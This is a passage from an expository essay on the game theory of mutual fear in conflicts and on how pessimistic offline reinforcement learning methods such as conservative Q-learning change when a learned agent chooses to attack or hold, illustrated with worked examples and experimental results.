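The rival also has to know about the penalty. If only my side has one and the rival doesn't know it, the rival reasons its way to q = 1, as before, and attacks. A penalty of 0.2 doesn't stop my side from attacking a rival that is certain to attack. If the rival does know, my side's penalty can keep the peace in most cases by itself, but it has to be at least 0.3. My side then holds despite the 5 percent risk of facing a committed aggressor, and ordinary rivals, knowing this, hold too.

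### Can talking stop the cascade?

As a remedy, Baliga and Sjöström propose that each side send the other a conciliatory or aggressive message before deciding whether to arm. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them has no direct effect on either side's payoff and binds nobody. The remedy seems too weak to work, since every government would like its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself. One might therefore expect every government to send the conciliatory message and none to believe it.

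They show that the messages can carry information because all governments want the rival not to arm, but some also badly want to know what the rival will do so that they can match it. In a simplified version with three kinds of government, very tough governments always arm, and normal ones arm only if they are almost sure that the rival will. Both kinds send the conciliatory message because they care mainly about keeping the rival unarmed. A fairly tough government wants above all to avoid guessing wrong, so it sends the aggressive message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty.

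This helps because fear spreads through the fairly tough governments. Suppose that in the cascade the 15 percent of agents with t between −1 and −0.7 identified themselves. The remaining agents would face a committed aggressor about 6 percent of the time when they met each other. At those odds, the most aggressive ordinary agents left, with t = −0.7, would lose slightly by attacking, so the cascade would not start. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if committed aggressors are rare enough, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

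Talk can't always prevent a surprise attack. In a model Schelling published in 1960, the danger comes from false alarms, and Baliga and Sjöström accept that talk can't fix an unreliable warning system. Talk also doesn't help if striking first brings such a large advantage that a government would attack even a peaceful neighbour. The historical record Baliga and Sjöström give is mixed. Churchill proposed a pause in building warships for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish position and an arms race followed. In 1935 Hitler signed a naval agreement that he did not intend to respect.

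### When players don't trust their own probabilities

The governments in that model trust their probabilities. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or not trusted, and it is probably a better description of most crises. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2005), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, model a player who has a best guess about the other side but isn't confident in it. The player values each action at

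λ × (best case) + γ × (worst case) + (1 − λ − γ) × (expected payoff)

Here λ measures optimism and γ measures pessimism. When λ = 0, γ plays the same role as g in the conflict game, and the rule becomes maximin when γ = 1.

A player who is equally optimistic and pessimistic can still end up attacking. In the conflict game, the belief that the player acts on is γ + (1 − λ − γ)q. If q = 0.1 and both weights are 0.2, this comes to 0.26, and the player attacks. Equal weights pull any belief towards one half, and in this game a player attacks when its belief is over one quarter. A player could therefore attack because it has lost confidence in its forecast, even if it gives the worst case no more weight than the best.

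In the equilibrium that Eichberger and colleagues define, each player's best guess includes only actions that are best for the other player, while the weights on the best and worst cases are fixed in advance. A player can therefore correctly guess that the other side will hold, yet attack anyway. In the conflict game, once γ exceeds 1/4, an agent attacks even a rival it expects to hold, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. Optimism can instead make peace the only equilibrium, but λ would have to exceed 3/4.

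### The peace-making game

Eichberger and colleagues apply their model to a conflict that two sides are trying to end. Each side chooses how much effort to put into peace, from 0 to 1, and loses c per unit of effort. If both make full effort, they get peace, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise, each gets ε times the square of their combined effort, where ε is less than 1/4. The jump in value at full effort represents the difference between peace and a war of very low intensity. Because each increase in effort adds more than the last, a side does best by making either full effort or none.

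If c is less than ε, both sides make full effort whatever they expect. If c is more than 1 − ε, neither makes any. If c is between ε and 1 − ε, there are two equilibria, one with full effort on both sides and one with none. Eichberger and colleagues consider this the realistic case for the Middle East or Northern Ireland.

For example, let ε = 0.1 and c = 0.4. My payoffs are then:

| | The other makes full effort | The other makes none |
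|---|---|---|
| **I make full effort** | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| **I make none** | 0.1 | 0 |

If the other side tries, I gain 0.5 by trying too, and if it doesn't, I lose 0.3 by trying alone. Suppose that I correctly expect the other side to try but give weight γ to the worst case. Trying is then better than not trying by

0.5(1 − γ) − 0.3γ = 0.5 − 0.8γ

This becomes negative when γ exceeds 0.625. No effort is then the only equilibrium, so both sides give up even though each would have responded to the other's effort. With no pessimism, a λ above 0.375 makes full effort the only equilibrium. Eichberger and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist for every cost strictly between ε and 1 − ε.

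They connect this to a remark by Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, that ambiguity had been present in every part of the Northern Ireland peace process and that the process could not have got so far without it. Their model gives a possible reason, which is that people who don't know the odds can be optimistic about them. The same ambiguity would have hurt the process if the participants had been pessimists, so the remark does not show that ambiguity generally helps peace.

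Own-value pessimism can also harm peace in this game, because the risky action is making an effort for peace. A side that lowers its estimate of the value of its own effort by more than 0.5 gives up even if it is certain that the other side will try. In the conflict game, the risky action is attacking, so the same pessimism discourages attacks.

### Complements and substitutes

The conflict game and the peace-making game are both games of *strategic complements*, in which the more one side takes an action, the more attractive that action becomes to the other. In games of *strategic substitutes*, such as Chicken, it becomes less attractive.

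Eichberger and colleagues prove which way pessimism moves both sides' actions when those actions are complements. Their result covers two-player games in which each side chooses from a continuous range, such as how many troops to send, and payoffs change smoothly. Suppose that a larger deployment by either side harms the other. A player who becomes more pessimistic gives more weight to the possibility that its rival will send many troops. Because deployments are complements, this makes sending more troops of its own more attractive. The rival responds by deploying more, which gives the first player another reason to add troops. Both deployments therefore rise, or at least do not fall, even if only one side has become more pessimistic.

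When there are several equilibria, the result applies to the highest and the lowest. With enough pessimism, only one equilibrium remains, and its deployments are larger than in any equilibrium without ambiguity. A player who gives most weight to the extreme cases hardly reacts to what it expects from the other side, so expecting peace can no longer sustain a peaceful equilibrium. If a larger action helps the other side, as effort does in the peace-making game, pessimism reduces the action instead.

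With substitutes, the steps push in opposite directions. Pessimism makes me more cautious, but my caution makes attacking more attractive to my rival. In the version of Chicken where attacking gains 2 − 7q, we again subtract a private reluctance t, this time ranging evenly from −6 to 8. If neither side is pessimistic, 38 percent of agents on each side attack. The table shows what happens when one or both sides give extra weight to an attack by the other.

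| My side's g | The other side's g | Share attacking on my side | Share attacking on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% | 40% |

In the last row, both sides are more pessimistic, and the other side attacks more often than before. Its own fear gives it a small reason to hold back, but my side's retreat gives it a larger reason to attack. Eichberger and colleagues give this as the reason their result does not extend directly to substitutes. Pessimism moves each side's best reply in a known direction, but the change in the equilibrium depends on how far each reply moves.

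The direction of pessimism's effect is predictable if the two sides are alike and respond in the same way, as in the second row. Eichberger and Kelsey (2006) prove in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* that in symmetric equilibria of games with substitutes, pessimism has the opposite effect to the one it has with complements. Real rivals are seldom so alike, and a difference in pessimism alone breaks the symmetry.

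Markets show the same contrast in a more familiar setting. Firms that compete on quantity usually face substitutes. A pessimistic firm fears that its rival will produce a lot, so it produces less, and if both firms are pessimistic, prices normally rise. Firms that compete on price usually face complements. A pessimistic firm fears that its rival will cut its price, so it cuts its own, and if both firms are pessimistic, both prices fall. Eichberger and colleagues suggest that pessimism might explain why some producers appear to be colluding when there is no clear evidence that they are.

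Whether actions in a military crisis are complements or substitutes depends partly on weapons and on how destructive a war would be. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) find that in a bargaining game with risk-averse players, actions are complements if the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. The examples here fit that pattern, since each side loses 1 from mutual attack in the conflict game and 6 in Chicken. So a change in technology could reverse the effect of distrust even if neither side's attitude changed.

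### A grandmother and a game theorist

These predictions are hard to test because an experimenter can't directly set how much ambiguity a player perceives. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006), in *Granny versus Game Theorist*, tried to vary it by changing the opponent. They recorded the choices of an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony and a professor of economic theory. They then asked participants at the University of Bonn, nearly all of them students, to play against the grandmother, the professor or each other. They told participants in the instructions that the grandmother had found the experiment somewhat hard to understand.

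The 54 participants each played twelve games: four with complements, four with substitutes and four with two equilibria. They learned nothing about their opponents' choices until the end. In the games with two equilibria, a risky action paid 100 if the opponent made the matching choice and nothing otherwise, while a safe action paid a fixed amount whatever the opponent did. That amount was 25, 70, 86 or 97, depending on the game.

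Eighteen participants played every game against both the grandmother and the theorist. Of these, 72 percent said they could predict the theorist better. They also chose the safe action more often against the grandmother, as the theory predicts.

| Type of game | Safe action against the grandmother | Safe action against the theorist | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | 36% | 21% | 0.11 |
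| **Substitutes** | 28% | 18% | 0.10 |
| **Two equilibria** | 55% | 33% | 0.08 |

None of these differences is significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the support is weak. In the games with complements, 44 percent of choices against the theorist were an action that neither standard game theory nor the ambiguity model predicts. Among other participants, those who faced only the grandmother behaved almost identically to those who faced only fellow students, but this comparison is also weak because only nine played against students.

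Changing the payoffs had a clearer effect. Participants generally chose the safe action more often when it paid more, and most of the tests were statistically significant. But a player with ordinary probabilities would do the same. Someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a match expects 80 from the risky action, and should take it if the safe action pays 70 but not if it pays 86. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to uncertainty about an opponent, but is weaker evidence that they distrust their own probabilities. Eichberger and colleagues assumed that participants disliked ambiguity rather than measuring this separately.

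### The preemptive strike game

Psychologists have tested reciprocal fear with a simpler game in which nobody can profit from attacking. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed it for *Preemptive strike*. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, by Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, used it in Japan with stakes of a few dollars. Each player started with 500 yen and could press a button at any time within 30 seconds. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 400. A later press had no effect. If nobody pressed, both kept their 500 yen.

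This design rules out greed as a motive, because a player who attacks ends with 400 yen at best and would have had 500 under mutual restraint. But some people might still attack out of spite, to make the other player lose more than they do. Simunovic and colleagues therefore included a condition in which only one player had a button. That player could do the same harm as before but had no attack to fear. About half of the players attacked when both could, but Mifune and colleagues report that only one participant in 26 attacked when the opponent could not.

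The large gap is good evidence that the attackers were afraid, but it doesn't show that they were too afraid. If both players press, each has about an even chance of being first, so each earns 250 yen on average. If the other player presses with probability q, holding earns an average of 500 − 400q yen and pressing earns 400 − 150q, so pressing is better when q is above 0.4. In Mifune and colleagues' experiment, about 40 percent of individuals who faced another individual attacked. A player who predicted this rate correctly would have expected about the same payoff from either choice. Some attackers may have been opponent pessimists, but others may have judged their opponents correctly. Mifune and colleagues did not ask players what they expected, so their data can't distinguish between the two.

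Simunovic and colleagues also divided players into minimal groups, which are formed on a trivial basis. Players were just as likely to attack a member of their own group as a member of another, so the fear did not depend on seeing the opponent as an outsider.

Mifune and colleagues tested whether real groups attack more or less often than individuals. They recruited 399 students and compared individuals with groups of three, which had five minutes to discuss their decision in a soundproof room. They predicted more attacks against groups because earlier research had found that people fear groups more than individuals, but the results did not support this. Individuals attacked groups about as often as they attacked other individuals, and groups attacked other groups at about the same rate. Groups that faced a single individual attacked about twice as often.

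Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations. Groups may have felt more threatened because a defeated group lost 1,200 yen in total, while a defeated individual lost 400, although each group member lost no more than an individual would. Alternatively, groups may have expected a lone person to fear them and therefore be likely to strike. This would be Schelling's mechanism, and it would also be a real case of opponent pessimism, since individuals were not more likely to attack groups. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

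A later replication in China found a much smaller gap between the two-sided and one-sided games. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, gave 140 students 150 coins (15 yuan) each. Pressing the red button cost the attacker 10 coins and the victim 100. When both players could attack, 57 percent did, close to the original result. But 32 percent attacked even when the other player had no button, so fear of being attacked can't explain every attack.

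The setting may explain some of the difference. Attacking cost only a tenth of the damage it caused, compared with a quarter in the Japanese game, so spite was cheaper. The instructions also described pressing the button as a way to prevent the opponent from causing a loss, so some players may have pressed it for protection without realising they didn't need any.

Liu and colleagues then had everyone play again with an extra blue button. Pressing it cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack, so frightened players could protect themselves without doing serious harm.

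| | Both players could attack | Only one player could attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressed red in the first game** | 57% | 32% |
| **Pressed red in the second game** | 13% | 17% |
| **Pressed blue in the second game** | 46% | 11% |
| **Waited in the second game** | 41% | 72% |

In the two-sided game, the share of players who pressed a button hardly changed, but most now chose the harmless one. This is stronger evidence of a defensive motive than the one-sided comparison, because attacking and defending cost the player the same. The 13 percent who still chose red did extra damage without benefiting themselves, and about as many did so when they faced no threat.

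Players in the two-sided game also reported more hope and more fear (4.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.9 in the one-sided game). In an analysis of why attacks differed between the games, fear increased attacking and hope reduced it, though hope did not significantly predict attacks in a simpler analysis. Players rated their fear by saying how worried they were that the other person would press the button, so the ratings may reflect what they expected as much as what they felt. They also gave these ratings after choosing whether to attack, when those who had attacked had a reason to say they had been worried.

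### Repeated games and arms races

Abbink and de Haan's 2014 first-strike game extends the dilemma over many rounds. As Abbink and colleagues describe it, either player can strike in any round. The victim loses almost everything and can never strike back, but the attacker gains no money. Up to 80 percent of participants still struck. The repeated rounds also gave some pairs time to build trust, and those pairs remained at peace.

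Abbink and colleagues added an arms race. In each of twelve rounds, players earned money from lotteries and could buy a rocket for one Australian dollar. A strike cost another 1.50 dollars. If the attacker had more rockets, the other player lost all earnings so far and 90 percent of later ones. If the attacker had fewer, only the attacker suffered these losses, and if the two had the same number, both did. Players who cared only about money would never have bought a rocket or attacked.

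Players struck much more often when one began with half a rocket more than the other, so that their forces could never be equal. They struck less often when they could earn money by bargaining. When players couldn't see each other's rockets, they bought about as many as before but struck much less often. This last result is the most relevant to own-value pessimism.

An attacker who can't see the other side's weapons doesn't know whether the attack will succeed or destroy the attacker instead. This uncertainty lowers the expected value of attacking, as a penalty b would, though here the doubt was justified. It also gave each player a reason to expect restraint, since the opponent faced the same risk. The experimenters hid the weapons from both players, so strikes could have fallen because players doubted their own attacks, because they were less afraid of being attacked, or both.

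## What do conservative offline methods actually mark down?

When Abbink and colleagues hid the rockets, the players' doubts were about attacking. A learning algorithm has no label for the dangerous action, only a record of past choices and rewards. Conservative methods lower the value of actions that this record supports poorly. This penalizes attacking (b) if past agents seldom attacked. But if they seldom held, it penalizes holding (k), which makes an attack more likely.

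### Correcting overestimates

Some of the best-known remedies for overestimation are hardly pessimistic. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) traces Q-learning's overestimation to using the same estimates both to pick the next action and to value it.

*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. In the earlier example of two actions worth 0, using a single set gave an average estimate of 0.5 for the chosen action. With two independent sets, the error in the valuation doesn't depend on the choice, so the estimate averages 0, the correct value.

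The correction can make estimates too low. Suppose that one action is worth 1 and the other 0, with the same errors of +1 or −1. The learner picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so its estimate averages 0.75, below the best action's value of 1. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that such underestimates can leave a learner settled on a policy that isn't the best one. But this error comes from mixing up the two actions, and it doesn't inherently favour holding over attacking.

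The idea is harder to apply with neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found that DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, overestimated substantially in some Atari games. Their fix, Double DQN, uses a delayed copy of the network as the second set of estimates. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the copy's errors resemble the original's, so some overestimation remains. They still aimed for accurate estimates rather than low ones, but trained two sets of estimates instead. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

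Clipped double Q-learning favors low values by using the lower of two estimates of the next state's value. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) describe it in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They accept that it may underestimate values because an agent avoids actions that look bad, so underestimates spread less through later updates than overestimates do. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on their algorithm, TD3.

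Taking the lower of two estimates penalizes noise. If each estimate is off by +e or −e with equal chance, the lower one is e/2 below the truth on average. Suppose the agent can judge the situations that follow an attack only to within 2 points, and those that follow holding to within 0.4. The estimated value of attacking then drops by 1 point on average and that of holding by 0.2, so the threshold for attacking rises from 0.25 to 0.45. For an agent that has seldom seen peace, the errors would be reversed and the threshold would fall to 0.05. Fujimoto and colleagues expect the preference for predictable states to make learning safer, but for an agent trained mostly on wars, war may be the more predictable state.

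### Subtracting uncertainty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that learning from a fixed record can go wrong even in a one-step choice. A learner that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward may well pick one that past agents rarely tried and that happened to go well, because an average based on one trial is very noisy. For example, if the only attack in fifty years succeeded by luck, attacking would look better than it is.

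Jin and colleagues' algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates every action's value from the recorded data and subtracts an uncertainty term, which has to be large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. It then picks the action with the highest value after the subtraction, and uses that value as its estimate of future reward when it moves one step back. Learners that can experiment often add a similar term instead of subtracting it, to encourage them to try unfamiliar actions.

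In its simplest form, the term is c/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the record and c sets the degree of pessimism. The table applies it to three records of 100 choices in the conflict game, assuming the estimates are otherwise correct.

| Record | Penalty on attacking | Penalty on holding | Threshold if c = 1 | Threshold if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95 holds, 5 attacks** | 0.45c | 0.10c | 0.34 | 0.51 |
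| **50 holds, 50 attacks** | 0.14c | 0.14c | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **5 holds, 95 attacks** | 0.10c | 0.45c | 0.16 | just below 0 |

With the last record and c = 3, the agent attacks even a rival that never attacks. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), a study of methods for choosing sequences of medical treatments, found that pessimistic value iteration is highly sensitive to the choice of c.

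Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm falls short of the best policy by at most twice the uncertainty that the best policy would encounter. Poor coverage of bad actions therefore doesn't weaken this guarantee. The guarantee limits the agent's losses, but it doesn't prevent the agent from attacking when it should hold. In the last row, at q = 0.1, the agent loses 0.6 on average by doing so. Holding is the best policy there and has a penalty of about 1.34, so the theorem would allow a loss of up to 2.7.

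This penalty shrinks as evidence accumulates. With 10,000 recorded choices, 5 percent of them attacks, and c = 1, the threshold is only 0.26.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that uncertainty estimates for neural networks had not been accurate enough to work well offline. Their method, conservative Q-learning or CQL, lowers values without measuring uncertainty. It trains the action values Q to minimize

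α × (average Q under μ − average Q under the data) + ½ × (average squared error)

The squared error measures how far Q is from its target, which is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what follows. μ is a distribution over actions that the designer chooses, and α is the strength of the pessimism. Minimizing the first average lowers the values of actions that are likely under μ. The second average is subtracted, so minimizing the whole expression raises the values of recorded actions.

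In the *tabular* case, where the learner stores a separate number for every state and action, the effect is easy to work out. Let T be an action's target and d the share of recorded choices in which past agents took it, which is an estimate of the behaviour policy. The terms that involve this action's value are

α(μ − d)Q + ½d(Q − T)²

Setting the slope to zero gives α(μ − d) + d(Q − T) = 0, and so

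Q = T − α(μ/d − 1)

CQL lowers an action's value if the action is more probable under μ than in the recorded data, and raises it if the action is less probable. These corrections average to zero over the recorded choices, because d(μ/d − 1), where d is the action's probability in the data, sums to zero over all actions. CQL therefore shifts value from actions that are rarer in the data than under μ to actions that are more common.

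CQL can still give a lower bound on what a policy will earn. It lowers the values of the actions that a policy μ takes by an average of α times the sum of (μ − d)²/d, which is never negative. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimate of the policy's value is then no higher than its true value, as long as α is large enough to cover sampling error. But the values of single actions can be too high. For example, if a policy attacks half the time, 5 percent of the choices in the record are attacks, and α = 0.2, CQL lowers the value of attacking by 1.8 and raises the value of holding by 0.09. The policy's value comes out 0.85 too low even though the value of holding is too high.

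A simpler version of the method leaves out the upward push and subtracts αμ/d from every action's value. This lowers all the values, but for the same μ, the difference between the two actions' penalties doesn't change. Only that difference affects the choice in the conflict game, so the simpler agent makes the same decision.

Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with the returns the trained policies actually earned. They used recorded data for a simulated hopping robot from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning. They included methods that take the lowest of several estimates, and BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the data. The table shows the predicted value minus the true value.

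| Record | Lowest of 2 estimates | Lowest of 20 estimates | BEAR | Simpler CQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium and expert** | +3.7 million | +24,000 | +66 | −151 | −43 |
| **Mixed** | +15 million | +2,500 | +1,399 | −23 | −11 |
| **Medium** | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 | −157 | −7 |

Taking the lower of two estimates, which is pessimistic in theory, produced enormous overestimates here. A likely reason is that both estimates came from the same dataset and shared its gaps. Only the two versions of CQL underestimated in all three cases.

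### The same game with two different records

Let α = 0.2 and let μ be uniform over holding and attacking. Apart from CQL's correction, the agent's value estimates equal the true averages, 3 − 7q for holding and 2 − 3q for attacking. The table varies only how often past agents attacked.

| Attacks as a share of recorded choices | Change in the value of attacking | Change in the value of holding | Attacks if q exceeds |
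|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | −1.80 | +0.09 | 0.72 |
| **10%** | −0.80 | +0.09 | 0.47 |
| **25%** | −0.20 | +0.07 | 0.32 |
| **50%** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **75%** | +0.07 | −0.20 | 0.18 |
| **90%** | +0.09 | −0.80 | 0.03 |
| **95%** | +0.09 | −1.80 | −0.22 (always attacks) |

With the peaceful record, the agent holds unless it thinks the rival is very likely to attack. At q = 0.6 it still holds, although attacking would earn it 1.4 more on average. With the warlike record, it attacks even a rival that is certain to hold, because it values holding at 1.2 instead of 3. Once attacks make up about 91 percent of the record, the threshold for attacking is below zero. The formula includes how often past agents took an action but not how much harm the action does.

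Warlike records are plausible, because an archive of wars or a log of combat simulations would consist mostly of choices to fight. A larger archive of the same kind would not help by itself. CQL's correction depends on the share of attacks, not their number, so 10,000 recorded choices give the same thresholds as 100. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller α is enough for their bound as the data grow, but the designer has to lower it.

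In practice, the main version of CQL makes μ proportional to e^Q instead of uniform, so μ favours the actions that currently look best. The penalty then falls most heavily on actions that look attractive but are rare in the data. This changes the size of the corrections in the conflict game. At q = 0.1 with the peaceful record, holding leads attacking by 1.3 instead of 2.5. The thresholds stay the same, because the two actions have equal value there and this μ picks them equally often. This result depends on the game having one step and two actions. In longer problems, the corrections build up over many steps, and a neural network spreads them to similar states and actions.

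The lower bound is proved only for a μ that matches the policy, so the proof also doesn't cover the uniform μ. With the peaceful record and q = 0.1, the agent always holds and expects 2.39, slightly more than the 2.3 it will get.

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that rare but good actions are a problem for CQL. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed expert and random behaviour in records of a million samples for two robots. As the expert share fell from 50 to 10 percent, CQL's performance fell too. A penalty on rare actions could explain this, but so could having less information about how to do well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The paper's own method sorts the samples into clusters and gives the small clusters more weight.

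### Staying close to the data

Other methods restrict the policy instead of lowering its values. Zhang and colleagues describe several. One selects only actions close to the recorded ones, and another penalizes the policy for differing from the behaviour policy, using *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Suppose an agent maximizes its expected payoff minus the KL divergence of its policy from the recorded choices. Its odds of attacking are then the recorded odds multiplied by e raised to the advantage of attacking. At q = 0.1, the agent correctly values holding at 2.3 and attacking at 1.7, so the advantage is −0.6 and the multiplier is about 0.55. If 5 percent of past choices were attacks, the agent attacks about 3 percent of the time. If 95 percent were, it attacks about 91 percent of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to what others did and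 not because it is pessimistic about peace.

CQL has a similar effect through a different method. Kumar and colleagues prove that it amounts to maximizing the return implied by the record, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. But in their tests on a record that combined random and expert hopping, CQL scored 110.5 on the benchmark's normalized scale, while the best policy-constraint method scored 11.1. They also found that a constrained learner can keep overrating actions it has never seen, because a neural network generalizes from recorded actions to unrecorded ones. On one expert dataset, the constrained policy got worse with further training.

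More recent theory emphasizes the record itself. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results from 2018 to 2025 and calls coverage the binding constraint on offline learning. A common measure of coverage divides how often the best policy visits a state and takes a given action there by how often the record does, and uses the largest such ratio. If always holding is best, the ratio is about 1.05 when 95 percent of past choices were holds, and 20 when only 5 percent were. The guarantees require more data as the ratio rises, and if it is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the past without further assumptions.

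When coverage is poor, Steier recommends estimating a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data before deploying the policy. Unlike a penalty, this kind of caution would lead an agent with only a warlike record to leave the decision to someone else instead of falling back on the familiar attack.

### The survival instinct

In some tasks, the recorded states and actions matter more than the recorded rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, many of them on wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. One task was to make a hopping robot move forward as fast as possible without falling. With one of the algorithms, agents trained on wrong rewards for this task often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and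 sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged them to.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to situations missing from the record, so it prefers policies that keep it in recorded situations for a long time, a preference they call a survival instinct. The recording stops when the hopping robot falls, so the long recordings are those in which it stayed up. A learner that favours long recordings therefore learns to hop, whatever the reward labels are.

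In a small grid world, for example, reaching a key earned +1 and touching lava earned −1. Recorded episodes ended early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration found the key when trained with each of the three kinds of wrong reward, while a policy that only imitated the recordings failed.

Li and colleagues' theorem gives two conditions for this result. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have what they call a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data also do well on the true reward. The second condition often fails. In the data for a running robot called halfcheetah, for example, all recordings have the same length, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Data from many different policies also helped less, because it gives agents more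 ways to stay within it, including bad ones.

Results also varied by algorithm. Two provably pessimistic algorithms were generally the safest, and they performed well despite wrong rewards when the data had a strong bias. They also generally matched or beat imitation on 15 robot-arm tasks that involved handling objects. CQL succeeded only sometimes.

If a designer can choose the data, this could make agents behave more safely. Li and colleagues deleted the unsafe steps from the data for several safety tasks and then ran the two pessimistic algorithms unchanged. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods and mostly behaved safely, except in tasks that involved moving in circles. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

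In a conflict, the effect would depend on what ends a recording. Suppose a war simulation stops when one side is overrun, which happens when only that side holds. A pessimistic learner would add some loss L to that outcome because it has no record of what comes next. Holding is then worth 3 − (7 + L)q, and the agent attacks when q is above 1/(4 + L). With L = 10, that threshold is 0.07, so the agent attacks at q = 0.1. Now suppose a supervisor instead stops the simulation whenever the learner's side attacks. The loss then applies to every attack, the threshold becomes (1 + L)/4, or 2.75, and the agent never attacks.

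Li and colleagues tested single agents, not competing ones, so this is arithmetic, not one of their findings. But they warn that bias in the data can conflict with what the user wants, and that in that case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

### What happens to the opponents in the record?

None of these methods requires a model of the other side. If holding earned 3 when rivals didn't attack and −4 when they did, and they attacked in 10 percent of the cases in which past agents held, the learner stores the average, 2.3, as the value of holding. In a longer conflict, it would likewise store a rival's habit of rearming as a chance that the border will be more heavily defended next year.

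The learner treats past opponents as typical. Jin and colleagues assume that the record comes from the same decision process in which the agent will act, and that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. They don't discuss opponents, but if the process includes a rival, the assumption implies that future rivals will behave like recorded ones. The agent's q is the recorded frequency of attacks, and its g is zero. An agent with a record of peaceful neighbours would therefore hold even if a new neighbour was about to attack. Its penalties would not reflect the danger, because they depend on how often its own side took each action, not on what the other side might do.

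A misleading record can still make rivals look worse than they are. Suppose past commanders held only when they were too weak to attack, and rivals exploited this weakness by attacking 40 percent of the time. When the commanders were strong and attacked, only 10 percent of rivals attacked as well. If the record leaves out the commanders' strength, the learner values holding at 0.2 and attacking at 1.7, so it attacks. A strong agent that held might have faced far fewer attacks. The missing information causes this mistake, which would occur even without pessimism.

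An uncertainty penalty can also depend on the rival indirectly. Holding earns either 3 or −4 and attacking earns either 2 or −1, so an unpredictable rival makes the rewards for holding vary more than twice as much. A penalty based only on the number of cases ignores this difference, but one based on the statistical error of each average includes it. At the same q, the record would need about 5.4 times as many holds as attacks for this second penalty to be equal for both actions. With equal numbers, holding would lose more value, even though the agent's estimate of q was unbiased. Methods that penalize variable rewards directly, or that plan for the worst plausible model of the environment, can penalize holding for the same reason.

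## When does caution about one's own returns become distrust of others?

Planning for the worst plausible model of the environment can penalize holding because other people are part of the environment. A learner without a model of its rival treats the chance of an attack much like the chance of a flood. Doubt about that chance is doubt about both the learner's own returns and the rival.

In a Markov game, the chance of a particular next state after my action is the sum, over everything the rival might do, of

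(chance that the rival does it) × (chance of that next state given both actions)

The learner estimates only its total return. If it assumes the worst about that total, it also assumes the worst about the rival's effect on it, even though nothing in its program refers to another agent.

### Planning for the worst model

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a Markov game with one agent. In a *robust* MDP, the designer specifies a set of possible probabilities for the next states, called the uncertainty set, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable member of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats this as a two-player game in which the second player picks the probabilities.

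In the conflict game, the uncertainty set is a range of values for q. Both actions earn less as q rises, so the least favourable value is always the top of the range, and the agent attacks if the top is above 1/4. Suppose the range extends two standard errors above the recorded frequency of attacks. After ten encounters with one attack, the top is 0.29, and the agent attacks. After twenty encounters with two attacks, it is 0.23, and the agent holds. More evidence about the rival reduces this kind of distrust, whereas a fixed weight g stays the same however many peaceful encounters there are.

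Robust MDPs are much easier to solve if the second player can choose separately in each state, or for each state and action. Grand-Clément relates separate choices in each state to games in which both players move at once. Separate choices for each state and action correspond to games of perfect information, in which the second player sees what the first has done. An agent that plans for separate choices for each action prepares for a rival that can respond to its action, even if the real rival must choose without seeing it. In the conflict game, this makes no difference when the range of q is the same for both actions, but it does make a difference when the range is wider for one of them.

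### Penalties on reward

*Model-based* offline methods learn a model of the environment from recorded data and train a policy partly on simulated experience. The policy may exploit the model's errors, such as by choosing an attack that succeeds only in the simulation. Two methods from 2020 guard against this by reducing the reward for uncertain actions.

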